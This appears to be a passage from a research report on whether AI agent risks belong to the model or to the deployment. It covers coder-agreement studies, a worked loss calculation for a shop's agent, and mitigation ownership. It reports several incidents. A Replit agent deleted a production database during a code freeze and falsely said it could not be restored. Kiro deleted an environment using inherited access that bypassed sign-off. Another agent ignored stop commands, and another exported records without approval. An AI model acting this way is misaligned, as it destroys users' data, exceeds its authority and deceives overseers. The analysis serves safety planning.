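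Finer levels may be possible if coders answer factual questions instead of choosing a level directly. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers will accept from AI, sorts their written answers onto a five-level scale using yes-or-no tests in order of increasing autonomy. The tests look for signs that the AI only makes suggestions, that a person signs off before its work takes effect, that a person can override it afterwards, or that a person merely watches. The first test that applies determines the level. A sign-off test would separate A from B if the incident report mentions the sign-off.

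### Agent or surroundings

No study appears to have asked coders to classify autonomy itself as a property of the model or of its deployment. The nearest substitute is to have them classify the source of a failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies failures as agentic, non-agentic or mixed, depending on whether the agent's behaviour, external conditions or the interaction between the two is mainly responsible. A failure is agentic if the agent keeps repeating a failed request and ignores the error message. It is non-agentic if the agent's request is valid but the outside service has changed or is unavailable, even though the user may see the same symptom.

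Two people independently coded 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers. Kappa for the source of the failure was 0.71 on the GitHub set and 0.79 on the research papers. In the pilot, before the coders had worked through the boundary cases, initial agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Training and clearer rules seem to have made a large difference, which is encouraging for anyone who wants coders to separate a model's contribution from its surroundings.

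But "agent" here covers more than the trained network, so an agentic failure could still be one that the maker of the coding product should fix. Coders can also put the hardest cases in the "mixed" category. If the shop's agent mistakes two customers for one and an overly broad login lets it delete the wrong record, "mixed" is a sensible answer, but it doesn't settle who should act. Coders might well agree less if a taxonomy forced them to choose between model and deployment.

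In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Four coders decided whether each one mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, required a process such as risk management, or required documentation. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders.

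Fleiss' kappa was 0.69 overall, but it was lowest for the risk-related category (0.61), compared with 0.66 for process and 0.73 for documentation. Between pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. At least one rater saw an AI-specific risk in 44 of the 87 requirements, but only 27 ended up in that category after a vote weighted by the raters' confidence. Some of this gap may exist because raters could add a second category.

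The results for human oversight are the most relevant to autonomy. Of the Act's 12 requirements on oversight, the raters classified eight as addressing AI-specific risks and four as process obligations. An oversight requirement can therefore belong to either category depending on how the law phrases it, and a taxonomy that treats oversight only as a company procedure would omit some of the risks.

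All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution. Lawyers, or staff at a company that deploys AI, might classify the requirements differently. Schnitzer and colleagues caution that agreement within such a group shows that people can apply the codebook consistently, but not that they apply it correctly. The raters had also practised on 21 of the 87 requirements and discussed their disagreements, which probably raised the final figures somewhat.

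Coders can also agree much less about where a safeguard is enforced than about the type of problem. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 for the main class of attack on an agent but 0.37 for where safeguards are enforced.

### Classifying agent failures

Studies of agent failures give some idea of how much agreement is realistic when coders classify complicated records. The best-known taxonomy from these studies is probably MAST, which Cemri and colleagues built for systems in which several AI agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of finished work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 among MAST's expert annotators. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the MAST study also concluded that better base models alone would not prevent all these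 failures.

That conclusion fits the deployment position, but the kappa doesn't test it, because two annotators can agree that nobody checked an agent's work and still disagree about whether the remedy is a better model or an extra check in the harness.

Other studies of agent failures report less agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators classified failures in multi-agent systems and could assign each failure more than one of four categories. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared the judgements of two separate panels of three annotators on 18 possible types of failure. The table compares their results with those of the studies above.

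| Study | What coders decided | Items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Low or high autonomy | 139 incidents | 0.95 |
| MAST | Which of 14 failure modes occurred | Records of agents at work | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues | Agent, external conditions or both | 150 and 80 failures | 0.71 and 0.79 |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | Risk, process or documentation | 87 legal requirements | 0.69 |
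| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Which of 18 failure types occurred | 182 failed attempts | 0.66 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Exact set of categories | 536 failures | 0.57 |

The three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* chose exactly the same set of categories in 280 of the 536 cases, or 52%. They agreed least, with a kappa of 0.37, on the category for agents that repeat themselves or stop making progress. This category is hard to apply because an agent that tries a second time may be stuck or sensibly checking its work. Exercised autonomy is hard to classify for a similar reason. When the shop's agent stops to ask about two accounts, one coder may record useful caution and another an inability to finish the job.

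*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts AI failures into six classes and reports a perfect kappa of 1.00, but only 20 incidents had a second coder. If the true rate of agreement were 86%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82, two coders would still agree on all 20 about one time in twenty. Bajaj discloses that the second coder had written a paper the study cites, and reports that this coder saw only the definitions and incident descriptions, not Bajaj's labels.

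In two of those 20 cases, a model invented legal advice or citations. The taxonomy has one class for the mechanism, a fault in the model's output, and another for the consequence, legal trouble for the model's users. Both coders chose the class for the consequence. If both had chosen the class for the mechanism, kappa would still have been 1.00, but the incidents would have counted as problems with the model.

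### Labels from machines

An organisation with thousands of incidents to code may want an AI model to do it. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to classify reports in the AI Incident Database under the MIT AI Risk Initiative's taxonomies and rate the severity of each harm. Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in around 20% of incidents. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones, and some of the largest came from reports that were inconsistent or lacked detail.

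This comparison is about severity, not autonomy, and it is a rough estimate rather than a kappa. Models have also improved a lot since April 2025. A stronger model should apply definitions more reliably, but it still can't determine an approval setting that no report mentions.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also finds that the method matters. Models that assigned failure labels directly from records of debates between agents were not reliable enough. They sometimes identified the broad category but struggled to attribute an error to a particular turn. Coders who classify autonomy have to make a similar attribution, since they must work out whether an action went ahead because the model chose it, the harness allowed it or a reviewer missed it.

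The list of categories can change the results even when the coders stay the same. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) gave one panel of AI models the same prompts with two sets of failure categories. The panel's agreement with experts was 0.52 with a set that researchers had written by hand and 0.68 with a set derived from the data. Low agreement on autonomy might therefore come from a particular taxonomy's categories, which its authors could fix without changing the coders.

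Agreement also rises when people check a machine's labels instead of choosing their own. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), two people who independently coded teachers' conversations with an AI reached a kappa of 0.59 for the teachers' requests and 0.30 for the AI's responses. When they reviewed labels that Claude had already assigned, the figures rose to 0.81 and 0.83. Some of the increase may be real improvement, because a good suggestion can clarify a difficult case. But reviewers who tend to accept Claude's labels will agree with each other even when the labels are wrong.

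### What a direct test would need

The existing studies suggest that trained coders can agree closely on a factual question about autonomy, such as who was involved when something went wrong, if the records contain the answer. People with little training often disagree about graded levels of autonomy, even when they agree about impact. None of the studies can show whether a single "model or deployment" entry would be reliable, or whether coders would agree more if they recorded capability and permission separately. Even a high kappa would not show that a placement was correct, because coders who share a definition can all make the same mistake.

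A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write several hundred descriptions of agents in sets of three, like the shop's, each set with the same model and task but different permissions. One group of coders would classify each agent's autonomy as a property of the model or of the deployment. Another group would answer two questions: what could this agent do unaided, and what could it do in this deployment before a person had to act? The second group should give the same answer to the first question for A, B and C, but different answers to the second. If they did not, the researchers would know which definition had failed.

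Some descriptions should leave out the approval rule, and coders should be able to answer "not stated". This would separate disagreements about definitions from disagreements about missing facts, which CSET's survey could not do. The coders should include staff from both model providers and deployers, because each side has an interest in placing risks with the other. Using 400 descriptions instead of 100 would shrink the margin of error in the invented example from about 0.18 to 0.09, enough to distinguish poor agreement from substantial agreement.

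## What misplacement does to mitigation planning

When coders misplace a risk, the effect on mitigation planning depends on what the risk's assigned owner can do about it. The table groups the main safeguards for AI agents by who can apply them.

| Safeguards | Examples | Who can apply them | What they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model measures | Leaving material out of the training data, retraining, delaying a release | The developer that trains the model | Every deployment of that version, including downloaded copies |
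| System measures | Separate practice and live databases, restore points, approval switched on by default | The maker of the product around the model | Every customer of that product |
| Permissions and procedures | A read-only login, an approval rule, a tested backup | The deployer | That deployer's own installation |

One company can occupy several rows. A taxonomy with only "model" and "deployment" categories has no obvious place for the maker of a coding product. That company may be unable to retrain the model or supervise its customers' reviewers, but it sets the defaults that customers start from. Changes to the model are also the slowest measures, because the developer has to retest the retrained model and customers then have to adopt it.

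### A permission risk filed under the model

Suppose the shop's agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year, and the model issues a destructive command, such as deleting a table, once in every 2,000 tasks. (These numbers, like the others in the shop example, are invented.) The shop can then expect five destructive commands a year. In configuration A, all of them run. In B, suppose the reviewer catches 80% of them. In C, the agent's login cannot delete anything. The expected number of losses is

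tasks × error rate × share of destructive commands that run

If the developer retrains the model and halves its error rate, the results are as follows.

| Configuration | Share that run | Losses a year, current model | Losses a year, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no approval | 100% | 5 | 2.5 |
| B: approval | 20% | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: read-only | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The zeros cover only this route. An employee in C could still run a destructive script that the agent had proposed.

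Moving from A to B prevents four losses a year, while retraining alone prevents 2.5. To match the approval step, the developer would have to cut the error rate by 80%, to one in 10,000 tasks. Even then, the shop would average one loss a year. If losses occur independently, that means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year, so the shop also needs a backup.

Suppose the shop's risk register lists "agent deletes live data" under model capabilities, and the next version of the model is six months away. The shop stays in A while it waits, and expects to lose 2.5 databases. If the risk had been listed as the shop's to mitigate, the shop could have turned approval on that day and expected to lose 0.5. The wrong placement raises the expected loss by two databases, even though the developer eventually improves the model. If the developer considers one error in 2,000 good enough, the shop will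 wait indefinitely, with no one there assigned to reduce the risk.

Approval beats retraining here only if the reviewer catches more than half of the destructive commands. A reviewer who has stopped reading them might catch one in ten, which would leave 4.5 losses a year. The shop would then do better to wait for the new model, or better still, to withdraw write access.

The two measures can also interfere with each other. Someone who reviews 10,000 tasks a year to find five bad ones already has little reason to stay alert, and has even less once retraining halves the number of bad ones. If the reviewer's catch rate then falls from 80% to 60%, the shop still expects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 loss a year, even though the developer could truthfully report that it had halved the error rate.

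### A capability risk filed under the deployment

For some risks, changing the model reduces risk more than changing a single deployment. Suppose 1,000 deployers run a model that can help someone break into computer networks, and each deployment carries an equal chance of misuse. If one deployer locks its copy down completely, the total risk falls by 0.1%. If the developer halves the usefulness of the capability in every copy, the risk falls by half. To achieve the same reduction, 500 deployers would have to lock down their copies completely.

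Even 0.1% may be optimistic, since an attacker blocked by one deployment can try another. In the extreme case, 999 deployers do everything right and all the attackers use the one remaining deployment.

A register that files this risk under deployment gives 1,000 businesses a task that none of them can complete. A shop can restrict its own agent, which it already had good reason to do, but it can't reduce the risk that someone else's copy of the model poses to a power company. Most of these businesses also couldn't test a model's hacking skill. The people most likely to misuse the model are deployers too, and they will ignore the entry.

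The figures of 0.1% and one half assume that misuse is spread evenly across hosts and that harm falls in proportion to capability. Misuse is rarely spread evenly. If one careless hosting company accounted for 40% of it, closing that host would remove 40% of the risk, provided its users did not move to another. Halving a capability may remove more or less than half of the harm. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Halving its success rate lowers that chance only to 94%. But if an attack needs three uncertain steps in a row, halving the chance of success at each step makes the whole attack one-eighth as likely to succeed.

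To limit misuse of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, a safeguard that only the developer could apply. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. After that, permissions set by Moonshot or a careful customer could not restrict copies run by anyone else.

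The score fell by about a tenth. If harm fell in the same proportion, the filtering did as much as locking down 105 of the 1,000 deployers in the example. That is a big assumption, because a test score doesn't measure damage. Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33%, so the release still gave the public a far better hacking tool. Anyone with the weights can also train the skill back in. Keeping the weights private would have been more effective and, like the filtering, was something only Moonshot could choose to do.

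Another drawback of measures that change the model itself is that they affect every user. Companies use a model's hacking skill to find flaws in their own software, and they lose that use if the developer removes the skill from the weights. Permissions can allow a skill for one user and block it for another, and a provider that keeps the model on its own servers can do something similar by checking customers before giving them access.

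### Counting a risk twice, or leaving it to nobody

A cautious assessor might list the shop's problem under both the model and its deployment, as "model issues destructive commands" and "agent has write access to live data". Both entries are correct, and in configuration A the assessor could reasonably put five expected losses a year beside each. A manager who adds them will get ten, although the shop can expect only five. The model's error and the shop's permission should be multiplied when estimating the loss, because neither causes a loss without the other.

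The same mistake inflates the benefits of safeguards. Approval alone prevents four losses and retraining alone prevents 2.5. These add up to 6.5, which is more than there were to prevent, but together the two safeguards prevent only 4.5. The sum is too high by two because it double-counts the destructive commands that retraining would have removed and the reviewer would have caught.

The credit each measure gets depends on which comes first. If the shop adds approval first, retraining prevents only another half a loss a year. If the developer retrains first, it can claim credit for preventing 2.5 losses a year, which leaves two for approval. Each party therefore has an interest in calculating its own contribution first. A register can avoid this dispute by having one entry for each way a loss can happen, with separate fields for the error rate and the permission, and an owner for each field.

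A risk can also end up with no owner. The developer may assume that customers will require approval for destructive commands, and so plan for one loss a year at a shop like this one. The shop may assume that the developer will soon halve the error rate, and so plan for 2.5. If neither does what the other expects, the shop stays in A with the old model and has five losses a year.

Some of the people harmed have no part in any of these plans. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That member had no connection with the agent, its user or the request, so a register that lists only the user's losses would have left them out.

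### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's live production database. Fortune reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and by SaaStr's account, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

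Replit's product made the deletion possible because it used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. In a post that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. The incident could still easily go into a risk register as a failure of the model to follow instructions.

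The company had begun to separate the databases by the end of that weekend, and its current rules resemble two of the shop's configurations. According to Replit's documentation, the agent reads a read-only copy of the production database and cannot modify the original, as in C. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, the customer must approve any changes to the database's structure before they take effect, as in B. Replit also saves the database's contents at each checkpoint so customers can restore an earlier state.

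None of these measures needed a better model, but Lemkin could not have put most of them in place himself. SaaStr accepts some blame for never having imagined that the development and live versions shared one database, but it also writes that nobody could enforce a true code freeze within Replit's architecture. Lemkin had ordered a freeze that the product could not carry out, and nobody was responsible for making it work. Classifying the risk under "deployment" and assigning it to the customer would have achieved little more than classifying it under "model", because the maker of the product had to act.

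The separation also leaves several problems. Replit's documentation warns that customers who rename a table have to confirm the rename when publishing, so they can still lose the data through an inattentive click. Replit's promise that the agent can't write to production covers the database that Replit manages, but an app may use an outside database that the customer has connected. A system measure can also be slow to reach every customer, as this one was for older apps. Under a previous system, copying an app left both versions on one database, and Replit did not shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

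The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it, but SaaStr writes that the claim nearly prevented this. Separating databases does not prevent false statements, and an agent in configuration C could just as easily tell the shop that its backup was useless. SaaStr reports that Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation, which should help if the agent simply lacked the information. If the model tends to invent answers under pressure, its developer also needs to address that. The incident therefore needed at least two entries with different owners.

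### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, citing the Financial Times, says that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Wang and colleagues add that Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes.

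Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers analyse their cloud spending, and led to no customer inquiries. The Standard reports that a spokesperson told Reuters it was limited to one of the two regions in mainland China. Amazon says it added numerous safeguards but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

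Amazon also called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That distinction holds only if "autonomy" means that an agent breaks out of its limits or acts against its instructions. If "autonomy" means granted autonomy, a role that lets an agent delete a live environment grants autonomy, so a mistake in the role is an autonomy issue. Under OWASP's scheme, the problem Amazon described would count as excessive permissions, one of the causes of excessive agency.

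The company mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. That is a fair point about the permission, but the outage required both the broad role and the agent's decision to delete the environment. In terms of the shop calculation, the role determined what share of destructive commands would run, but not how often the agent would issue one. Deleting a whole environment is a drastic way to fix a bug, and a careful engineer with the same role might have chosen something else.

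Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. An overly broad role does not explain why this default failed to stop the deletion. Somebody may have turned the prompts off, or approved the deletion without understanding it. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and peer review would help with both only if the reviewer reads the proposed change more carefully than the engineer did.

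Filing the incident under access control was practical because Amazon could tighten access without waiting for a new model. But if the inquiry ends at "not AI", nobody is assigned to find out how often Kiro deletes things when it has other options. Amazon both makes and deployed the agent, so the label did not shift responsibility to another company, but it may have shifted work between teams. The label also has commercial value to Amazon, which, Engadget reports, sells access to Kiro by subscription and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use the tool weekly. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may also have had their own motives.

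Even the number of incidents is disputed. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links a second outage to another Amazon tool, Q Developer, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting where staff were due to discuss the incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that its cause was a user error that the company's systems had allowed to spread too far. The deletion may have corrected a mistake. Still, a team planning its work from the original document would probably have reviewed how engineers use AI to write changes, and the edited version gave less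 reason to do so.

### Safeguards that miss some failures

Wang and colleagues argue from their collection of incidents that several common safeguards cover less than people assume. They think failures depend heavily on what people can see, stop and undo, so measures aimed only at the model or at the level of autonomy will underperform.

They argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails, not whether it fails, because all 12 of their failure modes appear at both low and high autonomy. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. When the shop moves from A to B, the same kind of loss still happens, but it is five times rarer. In their data, 54 of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to intervene involved high autonomy, while 49 of the 54 incidents of unhealthy dependence on an AI involved low autonomy. They warn that these counts reflect what the press reported,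 not how often failures happen. Even so, lower autonomy plausibly helps a good deal with sudden deletions and very little with a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot.

An approval step can fail because the agent skips it or because it is missing for the one operation that matters. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records without any approval after receiving a request phrased as routine administration. At AWS, according to Wang and colleagues, the agent inherited the authority of the person whose approval was supposed to restrain it. Reviewers can also fall into the habit of approving everything.

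The power to stop an agent is not much use either if the command does not reach it. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built with the OpenClaw software delete emails from her inbox, and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It carried on until she got to her computer and ended the process. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The shop's owner should therefore test the off-switch before relying on it.

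Safety benchmarks often test whether a model obeys harmful requests or follows hidden instructions. Many of the incidents involved neither. One user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, to tidy a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. A benchmark of harmful requests would not detect that kind of error, but other tests of the model could. A test on thousands of ordinary tidying jobs could estimate how often a model deletes something valuable, which is the error rate in the shop's calculation.

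Wang and colleagues also warn against treating a long period without trouble as a safeguard. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months kept his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his final trip. With an average of one loss a year in configuration B, the shop has a 37% chance of a year with none, so a first year without losses would be weak evidence that approval was unnecessary.

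Incident collections contain only failures, so they can show that approval sometimes fails but not how often it works. Wang and colleagues also included only incidents that arose in the interaction between an agent and the people around it. That suits their purpose, but it means their data cannot show what proportions of all AI failures come from configuration and from the model. They object only to the belief that autonomy levels, approval steps or benchmarks are enough on their own.

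### What model cards leave out

A model card is a developer's description of a model, often including its risks and limitations. A deployer might well start a risk register from one. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares 869 real incidents with 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The table shows the share of mentions and the share of incidents that fall into some of the main categories.

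| Type of risk | Share of mentions in model cards | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Safety failures and technical limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers wrote most about problems they could see in the model itself, such as biased or wrong outputs. This focus is reasonable because those problems account for about half of the incidents. Malicious use, where the harm depends on what people do with the model, received the least attention from developers relative to its share of incidents. Researchers' published risk frameworks come closer to that share, at 17%.

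A deployer that copied its risk register from a typical model card would thus have many entries about faulty outputs and few about people. Often the register would be empty. About 85% of the 64,116 cards with a risk section had no substantive information there, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled. Some of the remaining entries are too vague to act on. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", but a deployer can't tell from this whether to worry about fraud, false news or something else.

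Some cards do assign the deployer a task, for example by warning against relying on the model alone for urgent medical decisions. This is a sensible way to hand over a risk if the deployer reads the warning.

The comparison is indirect evidence about misplacement. It sorts risks by type, not by whether the model or the deployment determines them, and either can determine malicious use, as the Kimi example shows. Because the percentages are shares, a long list of bias risks shrinks the share of everything else. Journalists may also report a deepfake scam more readily than a model's poor handling of long texts. The cards date from July 2024 or earlier, when few developers were describing agents that could delete a database.

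### What nobody has measured

The argument that misplacement does harm is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and examples. Nobody appears to have compared the losses of organisations that classified the same risk differently. The shop's two lost databases come from invented numbers. In the Replit and Kiro cases, the companies changed their systems or access rules after the incident, so neither clearly shows a company leaving a permission risk unaddressed while it waited for a better model. The Kiro case suggests that the opposite problem can occur, where the explanation of an incident leaves out the agent's own behaviour, but Amazon may have examined that behaviour without announcing it.

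Misplacement may also matter less in a well-run organisation. A risk manager who finds "agent deletes live data" under model capabilities can still call the person who controls the logins. Misplacement is likely to do more damage where the parties are separate companies, as with PocketOS, or where a regulation or contract makes each party responsible only for the risks in its own category.

Public incident records would not currently settle the question. According to Wang and colleagues, neither of the two repositories they used records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. A study of misplacement would need those facts and, from inside the organisation, where staff first filed the risk and how many days passed before someone able to reduce it began work. For permission risks,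 the researchers could then compare the delay when staff filed them under the model with the delay when they filed them under the deployment. For capability risks, they would have to look beyond any one company, because a slow response may harm people who never dealt with that company.
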